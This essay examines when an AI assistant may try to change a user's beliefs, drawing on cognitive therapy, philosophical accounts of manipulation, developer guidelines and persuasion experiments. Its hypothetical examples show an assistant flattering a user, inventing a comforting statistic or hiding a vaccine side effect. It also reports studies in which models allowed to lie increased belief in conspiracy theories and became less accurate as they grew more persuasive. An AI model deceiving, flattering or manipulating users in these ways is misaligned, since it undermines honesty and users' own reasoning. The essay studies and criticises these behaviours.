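# When an AI assistant may try to change what a user believes

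## How cognitive therapists work with a patient's beliefs

When people ask AI assistants for help, they also reveal what they believe about their health, their colleagues, their government and themselves. Some of these beliefs are false, and some harm the person who holds them. The companies that build assistants have to decide how the assistants should respond. Cognitive therapists, who treat people by working on their beliefs, have dealt with a closely related problem since the 1960s.

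A user might write that a friend has not answered the message she sent yesterday. She concludes that the friend must be finished with her, and she wants help with a second message. The assistant could agree that the silence looks like rejection, or it could draft the message without addressing the belief. It could explain at length that people answer late for many reasons and that she is jumping to a conclusion. It could make up a statistic about how seldom friendships end this way, which might well comfort her. Or it could ask what happened the last time this friend went quiet, and go through the answer with her.

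Agreeing with her when the only evidence is a day's silence would be sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter a user beyond what the evidence supports. The made-up statistic is manipulation, which on most accounts means influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. The lecture is harder to fault because it is rational persuasion, an attempt to change a belief by giving reasons the person can assess, and its reasons are good. There is also a case for leaving the belief alone, since she asked for a draft, not an opinion. So the question is when an AI assistant may try to change what a user believes, and by what means.

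A short written reply can make a negative thought less believable. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, asked 389 adults, most of them students, to imagine one of four everyday setbacks, such as an unanswered message. Each participant then read a short reply that the team had drafted with the chatbot DeepSeek and edited. Some replies gave neutral information, some offered sympathy, some asked about the evidence, and some offered sympathy and then asked about the evidence. The last three styles all left the thought less believable than neutral information did, and the combined style had the largest effect. The study is limited by its use of imagined setbacks and of ratings taken straight after reading. The larger limit for this report is that a believability score doesn't show whether the influence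 was fair, since a convincing lie would have lowered it too.

The question is somewhat urgent because of how developers train assistants. After a model has learned to predict text, people or other models rate its replies. The developer turns those ratings into a score, called the reward signal, and trains the model further to raise it. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, training will favour agreement. A developer can add written rules, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it told its models that, by default, they should not try to change anyone's mind. But that rule is too broad to distinguish the question about the friend's last silence from the invented statistic, and therapists have drawn finer distinctions.

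### Beck's model

Aaron Beck, the American psychiatrist who founded cognitive therapy, began as a psychoanalyst. Psychoanalytic theory held that depression was anger turned inward, so he looked for hidden hostility in the dreams of depressed patients. He found less of it than in the dreams of people who were not depressed. Instead he found themes of loss and defeat, which his patients also talked about when awake. *Cognitive Therapy of Depression* (Beck, Rush and colleagues, 2024) describes his conclusion that the patients believed what they said they believed, and that a therapist could help them check whether it was accurate.

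In the theory behind cognitive therapy, a person's interpretation of an event shapes what they feel and do next. Someone who thinks elevators are dangerous feels fear and takes the stairs, even if the elevator is safe. Beck and colleagues give the example of a man who wants a job but does not apply because he believes he is incompetent and expects to fail. He stays unemployed, feels sad about it, and takes his unemployment as proof of his incompetence, although it resulted from his belief. Circumstances matter too, and painful thoughts often contain some truth. Mood also affects interpretation, since people in a low mood interpret events more negatively.

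Therapists call a quick, spontaneous interpretation of a situation an automatic thought. A more general belief about oneself, other people or the future often lies behind it. Beck and Fleming (2021) report in *A Brief History of Aaron T. Beck, MD, and Cognitive Behavior Therapy* that Beck's patients felt better when he helped them evaluate and change their distorted thoughts, and that the improvement lasted when he helped them do the same with the underlying beliefs. In the case of the unanswered message, "she is finished with me" is the automatic thought. The underlying belief might be "nobody could love me for long", but it might not be, and an assistant that has read only one message from the user can't tell.

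Cognitive therapists don't simply tell a patient that a belief is wrong, partly because the belief determines how the patient responds to the correction. *Cognitive Therapy of Affective Disorders* describes depressive thinking as a closed system in which people minimise or ignore evidence against it. The therapist therefore treats the patient's negative views as hypotheses to test, rather than accepting them as facts or dismissing them as errors. The therapist and patient test them together, which Beck calls collaborative empiricism.

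*Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale & Coding Manual* (Padesky, 2020) lists signs that a therapist is being collaborative and signs that a therapist is being empirical. A collaborative therapist holds a back-and-forth conversation instead of giving small lectures, asks out of real curiosity and waits for the answer. An empirical therapist is as curious about facts that fit the working theory as about facts that don't, and changes the theory when something unexpected turns up.

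In guided discovery, the therapist helps the patient examine the evidence, and the patient draws the conclusion. The therapist can still explain things. Neenan and Dryden, in *Guided discovery*, advise therapists to stop asking questions when a client would plainly benefit from a direct explanation, and Padesky's manual has therapists follow an explanation by asking the client to put it in their own words. Not all therapists agree that they should work on the content of a thought. Beck and colleagues note that some newer approaches make little or no attempt to correct thinking errors and teach patients to turn their attention elsewhere, which is roughly like an assistant drafting the second message and leaving the user's belief alone.

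### Padesky's four stages

The psychologist Christine Padesky set out a procedure for guided discovery, which she calls Socratic dialogue, in a 1993 lecture in London. She revised the procedure in a second lecture in Berlin, *Action, Dialogue & Discovery* (Padesky, 2019). Her running example is a client who says, "I looked so weird at the party."

The therapist begins with informational questions, such as "Who was there?", "What did you say?" and "How do you know you looked weird?" The last question matters most because it draws out the client's reasons for the belief without casting doubt on it. In 1993 Padesky would have kept to questions, but by 2019 she preferred to create information on the spot. The client shows how they think they looked, the therapist takes a photo with the client's phone, and they compare the photo with the picture in the client's head.

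The second stage, empathic listening, happens alongside the first. The therapist acknowledges how distressing the evening must have been without agreeing that the client looked weird, a distinction that sycophantic replies miss. The therapist also listens for what is missing. The client has described their own sensations and impressions but nobody else's reactions, so the therapist asks what other people said about how the client looked. Or they role-play the conversation on video and watch it back. The therapist then remarks that the client seemed nervous at first and less so after a few minutes, and asks whether that matches the client's experience.

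Something a patient leaves out may not be important. Padesky's manual describes a man who said his life lacked meaning and then talked for ten minutes without mentioning his wife or children. When the therapist asked how they fitted in, he began to cry, and his distance from his family turned out to be a major part of the problem. According to the manual, another client might have answered that he was looking for a different kind of meaning, a purpose beyond his family. The therapist had a hunch about the omission, but the question left the man free to say the hunch was wrong.

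The next step is a summary, preferably written. Padesky gives two reasons. Patients answer questions one at a time and forget what they said five minutes earlier. Therapists sort the answers in their heads according to a theory and are liable to lose whatever doesn't fit. A sheet that both can see helps with both problems, since the patient can add what the therapist left out. For the party, it might list the patient's hot face and shaking voice, the fact that no other guest commented, and how the patient looked on the video.

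Padesky says the therapist should be a "humble parrot" and summarise in the client's exact words, though in the 1970s she taught student counsellors to do the opposite. If a client says "I had a tough week" and hears back that the week was challenging, the client has to stop and consider whether it was challenging, and whether the therapist thinks they can't handle a tough week. Padesky argues this from clinical experience and cites no experiment comparing the two methods, but the concern also applies to AI assistants. If an assistant restates the message about the silent friend as "you're feeling insecure about this friendship", it adds a diagnosis the user didn't make, and she may end up discussing that instead of what she wrote.

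The client reassesses their original belief only in the fourth stage. The therapist asks what the client makes of the summary (Padesky calls this an analytical question) and how it fits with what they first believed (a synthesizing question). The wording of these questions allows the client to conclude that they looked fine, or that they did look odd for the first ten minutes and nobody minded.

Since 1993, Padesky has added other questions, including which of the ideas on the page would be most helpful, and she now says that therapists can choose language that makes change easier. This seems reasonable for a patient deciding how to live with shyness. But when a user is wrong about a drug dose or an election result, the idea that sounds most helpful may not be the one with the best evidence, and an assistant that asked only which idea was most helpful would make it easier for the user to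 settle on a comforting but false belief. It is safer for an assistant to borrow Padesky's older question about how well an idea fits the evidence.

Padesky's manual also describes a client's "Yes, but…" as a sign that the process has gone wrong. Clients rarely say this about their own discoveries, so the therapist has most likely just given advice or drawn the conclusion for them, and should go back to the skipped stage.

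### Experiments

Cognitive therapists often prefer to test a belief by doing something rather than only talking about it. They call this a behavioural experiment. Padesky describes one for depressed clients who say they have no energy for any activity. The client rates their energy from 0 to 100, walks across the office with the therapist to look at a poster, talks about what they like and dislike in it, goes to the window to look out, and then rates their energy again. If the rating has risen, the client has seen that activity can raise energy. If it hasn't changed, the client has found that activity is possible on low energy. If it has fallen, the two of them look for the reason, which might be brooding or physical weakness.

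A sceptic could object that no result of the exercise would confirm the client's original belief, and the objection is partly fair. The client claimed that activity was impossible, and a walk across the room disproves that whatever the second energy rating is. But a fall in energy is some evidence for a milder version of the claim. A therapist who always had another explanation ready would not be testing anything, so the exercise depends on the therapist's willingness to accept "physical weakness" as a real answer.

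People with panic attacks tend to read a racing heart or dizziness as the start of a catastrophe. *Thought Field Therapy Compared to Cognitive Behavioral Therapy and Wait-List for Agoraphobia*, a report on a clinical trial, describes therapists who aimed to form a "scientific team" with each patient. Patients breathed too fast on purpose, or drove up their pulse, and found that the feared sensations came and then faded even though they did nothing to stop them. Therapists who treat panic usually firmly expect this result. The experiment still has an advantage over a lecture with the same content, because the patient does not have to take the therapist's word for it.

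An assistant that works only in text can help a user design a test of a belief, though it can't be there in person to carry it out with them. The user whose friend hasn't replied, for example, could check how long the friend took to answer the last ten messages.

### Stuart

Padesky explained the purpose of this work in 1993 with the example of a depressed man named Stuart, who said, "I'm a complete failure in every way." One therapist tried to change his mind by reminding him of his successes. A second therapist helped him work out that he wanted to talk to his children more, laugh more, and encourage them. By the end, Stuart had agreed to try these things in the coming week. In 2019 Padesky suggested that Stuart could take the work further by writing the ideas down in his own handwriting, or by testing a belief such as "If I talk to my children more, then we will feel closer."

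The first therapist was surely right on the facts, since a single success refutes "in every way", but Padesky objects to the purpose of the questioning. In the early 1990s, she recalls, many cognitive therapists taught Socratic questioning as a way to change minds, and she thought it should guide discovery instead. In excerpts from her 1993 lecture, published in a-n's blog post *Socratic Questioning, Christine A Padesky*, she contrasts therapists who think their job is "changing distorted thinking" with those who teach clients to evaluate their own thoughts and circumstances and make choices that suit them. In her later manual, the rule for therapists is to follow the data and not aim for an endpoint fixed in advance.

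Waltman (2020), in *Rethinking How We Teach Socratic Questioning*, uses "provided discovery" for the opposite habit, in which the therapist tells the client which conclusion to reach. He objects that a therapist who does this will have to repeat the same answer week after week, because it doesn't sink in. He also cautions that a purely positive thought tends to be brittle if it doesn't fit the client's life, so he looks for one that accounts for the evidence on both sides and that the client finds believable. By that standard, telling the worried user that her friend obviously adores her would be poor help, even if she liked hearing it.

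Padesky presents Stuart's case as a teaching story, not as proof that the second therapist got better results, and research on Socratic methods is fairly young. The case also slightly favors the second therapist's approach. That conversation ends with things for Stuart to try with his children, which is enough because "failure" is his judgment of himself, and he may stop believing it after a better week even if no one has refuted it. Many beliefs that users share with assistants are not judgments of this kind. If someone believes that a vaccine contains a tracking chip, talking about their hopes as a parent won't change that belief.

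Cognitive therapists disagree about whether they should try to correct a patient's beliefs. Beck and colleagues say that cognitive therapy focuses on identifying and correcting dysfunctional beliefs. In *Unresolved issues regarding the research and practice of cognitive behavior therapy*, Kazantzis, Fairburn and colleagues asked a panel of experts whether guided discovery is meant to inform patients, correct them or dispute with them. The two camps have more in common than this disagreement suggests. Beck's therapist tests a belief with the patient despite expecting it to be wrong, and Padesky's, who refuses to aim at a conclusion, still spends the hour on the beliefs that seem to be doing damage.

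### Joint inquiry, consent and ownership

Three norms from this practice can guide an assistant. The first is joint inquiry, in which the assistant and the user examine the belief together as a hypothesis. The assistant is as open to evidence for the belief as to evidence against it.

The second is consent, where the comparison with therapy is weakest. Patients have usually come because something hurts, and they have some say in what the sessions cover. *An Updated Systematic Review and Meta‐Synthesis of Service User's Experiences*, which pools interviews with people who had cognitive therapy for psychosis, reports that the therapy felt collaborative to them when therapists avoided jargon and invited them to negotiate the agenda and agree on goals. The user with the silent friend asked for a draft and has not negotiated anything with the assistant. To question her belief, the assistant needs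 consent to challenge, meaning her explicit agreement or good grounds for inferring it.

The third is ownership of the conclusion. Padesky wants clients to recognise the ideas in the written summary as their own, which is why she likes to see it in their handwriting. The matching standard for an assistant is a user-owned conclusion, meaning one that the user reached by weighing reasons, can explain, and remains free to reject. The woman with the unanswered message would own her conclusion if she could say why she now thinks her friend is probably just busy. She would also own it if she had scrolled back through a year of her friend's prompt replies and still thought something was wrong.

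## What makes an influence on belief manipulative

If an assistant comforts the woman with an invented statistic, her new conclusion isn't her own, because the reason she would give for it is false. Most people would call that manipulation without needing a theory. It is less clear whether a reply is manipulative if it plays on her guilt about doubting a friend, or if it lists the friend's quick answers and leaves out the slow ones. Philosophers have offered several definitions of manipulation, which give different results in cases like these.

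*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), starts with ordinary examples. Irving wants Tonya to change her plans, but his reasons haven't persuaded her. He could exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. All of these could reasonably be called manipulation. A definition has to cover most of them without also covering honest advice, and none of the proposed definitions does this cleanly.

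### Influence that bypasses reason

The best example for this familiar definition is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message flashes too fast to notice and the viewer wants a Coke without weighing any reasons. Such adverts probably don't work that way, but if they did, they would clearly be manipulative.

But almost nothing on Irving's list bypasses reasoning so completely. Tonya thinks about what he says, and her guilt becomes one of the things she weighs. The same is true of a chatbot that works through text, since a user has to read and understand a reply before it can affect them. Read strictly, the definition would therefore count almost nothing a chatbot could do as manipulative.

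A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad. It would include showing graphic pictures of lung damage to a smoker who already knows the risks, dressing up for a job interview, and asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do.

Framing is a borderline case. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Because a surgeon has to state the number one way or the other, some philosophers conclude that deliberately picking the more persuasive way can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, an assistant has to choose its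 words and the order of its points, but this doesn't justify choosing them by how persuasive they are.

### Faulty beliefs and misplaced feelings

Noggle's own account, from 1996, concerns the state of mind the influencer is trying to produce. In his view, beliefs, desires and emotions have norms. A belief should be true, a person's attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulative action is "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate ...". Shakespeare's Iago is an example, because he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion.

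Unlike the bypassing view, this account can tell good emotional appeals from bad ones. If Tonya's plan is seriously wrong, guilt is the right thing for her to feel, and Irving may not be manipulating her by pointing that out. Similarly, an assistant may alarm a user whose chest pain needs a doctor, but not one whose friend has been silent for a day.

Open pressure is the main counterexample. If Irving really will end the friendship unless Tonya gives in, she is right to believe it and to worry, yet people call his threat emotional blackmail and count it as manipulation. Noggle has since widened his account to say that pressure gets people to act against their better judgment, which is also a kind of mistake. It isn't clear that all pressure works this way. This gap in the account probably matters less for beliefs than for actions, because nagging rarely convinces anyone, though it may get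 them to stop arguing.

Philosophers who like this approach also disagree about whose standards count. Noggle and Claudia Mills ask whether the influencer regards the belief or reason as faulty, while Jason Hanna asks whether it is actually faulty. Suppose a model repeats a false medical claim from its training data, with no sign that the claim is false. The falsehood counts towards manipulation by Hanna's standard, but by Noggle's it is an honest mistake, which seems the better description. However, Noggle's standard depends on what the influencer believes, which is harder to establish for a language model than for a person.

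### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition fits misdirection and gaslighting well. It also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since someone who hears an argument or faces a threat can see what the other person is doing.

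The strongest counterexamples are cases of open manipulation. Klenk (2021) collects several in *(Online) manipulation*. In one, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, a worker wants a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse before their managers decide on a promotion. He drinks in front of the colleague, offers drinks, and doesn't hide his aim.

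Klenk also has an argument that doesn't rest on examples. He reads Susser and his co-authors as saying that manipulation requires the target to stay unaware of it. On that view, a car buyer who sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride hasn't been manipulated, although the salesman did exactly what he would have done to anyone else. Responsibility then shifts towards the victims who fail to notice, and governments may find it easier to teach the public to be vigilant than to restrain the manipulators. A defender could instead define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, which would cover the salesman but not Janice's father, who wasn't trying to hide anything.

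### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's alternative account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be to do so. Roughly, the manipulator would have used the method even if it had shown the person no such reasons. Janice's father counts as a manipulator if he chose guilt because it works on her. Klenk first called such influence "careless", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

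Klenk himself raises the most awkward cases for his definition. Parents often use whatever works to get small children to do things, since the children can't yet follow the reasons. Officials who arrange choices so that people pick the healthier option may care a great deal about those people's reasons, but they don't choose their methods to reveal those reasons. Klenk accepts that both groups manipulate. He treats the word as morally neutral and suspects that parents' manipulation is often permissible. His position is consistent, but a developer deciding what to forbid also needs a theory of when manipulation is wrong.

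The account still suits AI better than its rivals in one respect, because it doesn't require an intent to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever gets more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. Such an algorithm could easily end up using tactics that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say manipulation requires intent, and others speak of "manipulation-like" influence. Another option is to blame the designer for taking too little care to prevent such tactics.

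Training on a reward signal raises the same problem, since it can favour flattering or frightening replies whether or not they give the user a reason to believe what they say. The blog post *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns of "unwitting manipulation", in which people with no bad intentions manipulate others through generative AI.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone needs a single definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint, then asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable. This is probably the sensible course for a company writing rules for its models. The company can forbid invented statistics and guilt trips without settling what they have in common.

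### True arguments with evidence left out

An assistant could avoid every tactic on Irving's list, give only true premises and sound arguments, and still manipulate a user. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks these facts would mislead him, so she keeps them out of the conversation.

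Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim. She sincerely believes the claim is true and justified. She knows of accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against it. She deliberately leaves that information out because she fears it will lead him to the wrong conclusion. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

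Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether a vaccine is safe. The assistant gives several accurate reasons to think it is, but omits a rare side effect because the parent seems likely to overreact to it. Every sentence is true, and so is the conclusion. But the parent finds the case more convincing because they believe they have heard all of it.

The definitions are surprisingly hard to apply to this case. The parent is reasoning throughout, so strictly speaking, nothing has bypassed their reason. Noggle's account covers the case only if a true belief can fall short of its ideal by resting on partial evidence. Klenk's may not cover it either, since the assistant wants the parent to see some reasons, but not all of them. Susser and his co-authors' account fits best, because the omission works only while the parent doesn't know about it.

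Under the conditions, an answer can also be incomplete without being manipulative. Anna has no duty to search her memory for objections, and she may put her best points first. If she has time for only a few arguments, she can leave out the facts about fetal development without manipulating Bob. Lack of time is no excuse in a long or repeated conversation, and mentioning the facts only in the small print, so that he will miss them, counts as suppressing them. Leaving out information is suppression only if the information is true, so an assistant that ignores a false rumour about the vaccine isn't suppressing evidence.

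The listener's expectations also matter. People know that salespeople and politicians argue for one side, and can look elsewhere for the other. Breakey considers doctors a less clear case, because patients expect them to keep to medical science but also to raise anything relevant to the patient's decision. A general-purpose assistant is more like a doctor than a salesperson, because most users come to it for an answer, not a pitch. The norm of joint inquiry is even stricter, and an assistant that followed it would have mentioned the side effect.

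### Google DeepMind's taxonomy

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) tries to meet developers' need for an account of manipulation they can apply to a model's replies. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and Susser was one of the outside academics. The paper divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion, and persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation in which the target comes to hold a false belief.

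Rationally persuasive and manipulative outputs are both likely to shape, reinforce or change what a user believes, prefers or does. A rationally persuasive output does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while a manipulative one exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making. The team quotes Susser's earlier definition of manipulation as intentional and covert, but its own definition of a manipulative output doesn't require intent or concealment. A developer can therefore apply the team's definition without first deciding whether a model has intentions, and the definition can cover an open guilt trip.

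The team also distinguishes harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Manipulation damages a person's autonomy even when the outcome is good, while rational persuasion does not, though its outcome can still be harmful. For example, sound arguments for a healthier diet could lead someone into an eating disorder. The team concentrates on process, partly because outcomes depend so much on the user. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight.

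Six groups of mechanisms follow, which the team ranks by their risk of harming the process:

| Risk | Mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | False expertise, posing as a human |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, threats |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Flattery, sycophancy |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism | Simulated feelings |
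| Intermediate | Changing how choices appear | Framing, cherry-picking |
| Lower | Personalisation | Adapting to a user's views or preferences |

El-Sayed and colleagues say the ranking isn't exact, and Breakey's argument gives a reason to question it. Leaving out the vaccine's side effect is cherry-picking, which ranks below fearmongering, but it may do more damage because the user is less likely to notice it. The team's example of personalisation is an assistant that recommends the train for its speed to a traveller in a hurry, and for its low emissions to one who worries about the climate. That seems fine, but personalisation looks less innocent when an assistant gives each user only the reasons likely to move them, because it is then cherry-picking too.

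The authors concede that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. The authors also treat an argument in technical language that the user can't follow as manipulation masked as rational persuasion. A classifier that only checked whether a reply contained facts and reasons would miss the manipulation in both cases.

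### Anthropic's disclosure test

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have, defines manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. As a rule of thumb, it is a red flag if Claude wouldn't be comfortable sharing how it is trying to influence someone, or if it expects the person to be upset on finding out.

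The test works well on the vaccine case. An assistant could hardly tell the parent that it had left out a side effect because it thought they would overreact, and the parent would be right to be angry. Breakey applies a similar "sunlight test" to Anna, whose method works only as long as Bob doesn't know about it. So the test can flag a reply containing only true statements, which a check for facts and reasons would pass.

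The disclosure test misses manipulation that is done openly. For example, a user who is losing her religious faith might ask an assistant what it thinks. The assistant replies that giving up her faith would break her mother's heart, and says plainly that it is mentioning this to keep her from leaving. It has disclosed its method, but as a way of changing what she believes, the reply is still a guilt trip, because her mother's grief is not evidence that the religion is true. The constitution rules this out elsewhere, by allowing appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. The test also fails when a model doesn't notice that it is influencing someone, which is fairly likely if the habit came from training.

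People can also resent an influence that isn't manipulative. Breakey describes a man who can't tell science from pseudoscience and grows resentful when a scientist keeps passing over things he finds relevant. Nobody is manipulating him, though he may think so. A user who believes that vaccines contain tracking chips might be just as upset to learn that an assistant had seen no point in mentioning a hoax video. That user's anger is about the disagreement, and a model that treated it as a sign of manipulation would end up agreeing with the people who are hardest to correct. It would help to ask whether the person would object to the method even if they shared the assistant's view of the facts. This question separates the parent in the vaccine case, who probably would object, from the user upset about the hoax video, who would not.

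### Manipulating someone towards the truth

The assistant that hid the side effect left the parent with a true belief and may have led them to vaccinate their child. Philosophers call this kind of interference epistemic paternalism, which means controlling what someone gets to know, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. Courts do something similar when they keep a defendant's past misconduct from a jury.

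Stephen John, whose view Breakey reports, defends a version of it for climate science. He argues that the public has an idealised picture of how scientists work, so when people learn of normal practices, such as excluding some data sets, they wrongly start to doubt that the planet is warming. John concludes that experts may keep some of their practices from the public, since they should serve its interest in having true beliefs. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij adds that in the relevant cases people want true beliefs only as a means to something else, such as safe medicines or correct verdicts, so interfering with how they reach those beliefs leaves their autonomy intact.

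Breakey replies that this depends on what the person values. Jurors want to reach the right verdict, know that rules limit what they hear, and would presumably agree to those rules. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller probably also just wants the correct number. But people also care about thinking things through for themselves, and the woman who is losing her faith would not want an assistant to steer her to the right answer, whatever that is.

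He also doubts that the person ends up better off. The parent has a belief they can't defend, and if they read about the side effect next month, they will have no answer to it and a new reason to distrust the assistant. They are also still prone to overreact. In terms that Breakey takes from David Godden, their epistemic situation has improved but their epistemic agency has got worse. The persuader may also be wrong, and by hiding the evidence, Anna loses the chance that Bob will correct her. This is a bigger problem for an assistant, since Askell and colleagues point out that Claude talks to many people at once, and it could repeat the same mistake with all of them.

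These arguments are mostly about consequences, and they leave open whether manipulation wrongs someone who benefits from it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Most people would forgive him, but it would have been better if he had found an honest way to do it. This suggests that manipulating someone is still wrong to some degree, even when the outcome is good and matches what she had decided for herself.

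Sarah Buss disagrees that autonomy explains much here. A manipulated person still makes her own choice, Buss argues, and much of harmless human life, including courtship, involves manipulation. The parent does still choose, but someone else has edited the record they choose from, for reasons they would probably reject, and that seems enough to wrong them. The wrong can be outweighed, and Breakey allows for this in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes, but a parent with time to ask questions about a vaccine is not in one. Godden would allow an interference that leaves the person able to understand and endorse it later. Years of schooling might meet that condition, but a single chatbot conversation rarely would.

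### The European Union's prohibition

The law sets a much higher bar. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which would ban AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm to them or others.

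The wording is ambiguous about intent. A distorting effect is enough, which would help against a system that learned its tactics from a reward signal, but "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. The harm threshold is clearer. A chatbot that tricked a patient into stopping essential medication could meet it. The invented statistic about friendships almost certainly would not, since the worst likely result is an awkward message. The draft ban also would not cover an assistant that deceived someone into a belief they never acted on.

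## Persuasion by argument and its limits on contested questions

An assistant can be very good at changing minds without inventing statistics, using guilt or leaving out inconvenient facts, because it can argue openly from evidence. Philosophers usually treat open argument as the honest alternative to manipulation, but that doesn't settle whether an assistant may argue with any user about any subject. Recent experiments have made this question more pressing by showing how well argument works.

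One moral reason to argue with people is that offering them reasons respects them as people who can use reasons. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, imagines David, a professor on his way to give a lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets a pregnant waitress named Rebecca. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence ready but keeps it to himself because he has decided that she can't weigh it properly. Galley calls this paternalistic. David shows this respect to his lecture audience but not to Rebecca. An assistant would make the same mistake if it dropped the subject whenever a user seemed impossible to reason with.

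Galley also describes how an argument can go wrong even if it contains only reasons. A persuader may want the other person to understand the reasons but leave them no room to argue back, as if they only needed to think harder to see that he is right. Galley says this gives the persuader an "authoritative air". A chatbot always lets the user reply, but it can come close to this fault if it immediately answers every objection with several paragraphs of facts.

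### Arguing with conspiracy believers

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in which arguments from an AI model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then either argued against those reasons or chatted about something unrelated. The arguments lowered belief by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, far more than corrections usually achieve, and the researchers still found an effect two months later. Many psychologists had doubted that facts could do much to change such beliefs, which seemed to rest on distrust or group loyalty.

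It wasn't clear why this worked. Participants might have deferred to a machine they took to be neutral, or warmed to a patient listener. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested such explanations in two experiments with 2,193 American adults, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In the standard version, the average fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first experiment and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second. The average fell by only 1.4 points in a control group that talked about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. Most believers still kept their belief, and even in the second experiment only 23% of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it.

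The effect clearly weakened only when the team told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, which lowered belief by just 3.8 points. Neither presenting the exchange as a debate nor halving the length of the replies made a detectable difference. A single tailored message had about four-fifths of the effect of a full conversation. The experiments could detect only fairly large differences, so rapport may still help a little.

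The team warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The method therefore works even when people are told about it, whereas an invented statistic would stop working if people were told it was invented. In another version, the team told the model to inform people and not to persuade them, and belief fell by 11.6 points. Padesky wants therapists to stop trying to win the argument. An assistant could apparently do the same and change just as many minds, provided it still supplied the counterevidence.

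In all these conversations the model argued for what the evidence supported. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Models with permission to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than people who heard the case against it. So a user's feeling that they worked something out together with an assistant is poor evidence that they did. Later corrections reversed the effect, and an instruction to give only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting conspiracies.

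### More claims, less accuracy

Political persuasion also depends mostly on information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the models argued for an assigned position. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, was less effective than the simple instruction to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the user added less than half a point. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate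 effect.

The team then assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For example, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team also had the chatbot send whichever of at least twelve possible replies a second model predicted would persuade the user most. Among open-source models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the settings the team estimated to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

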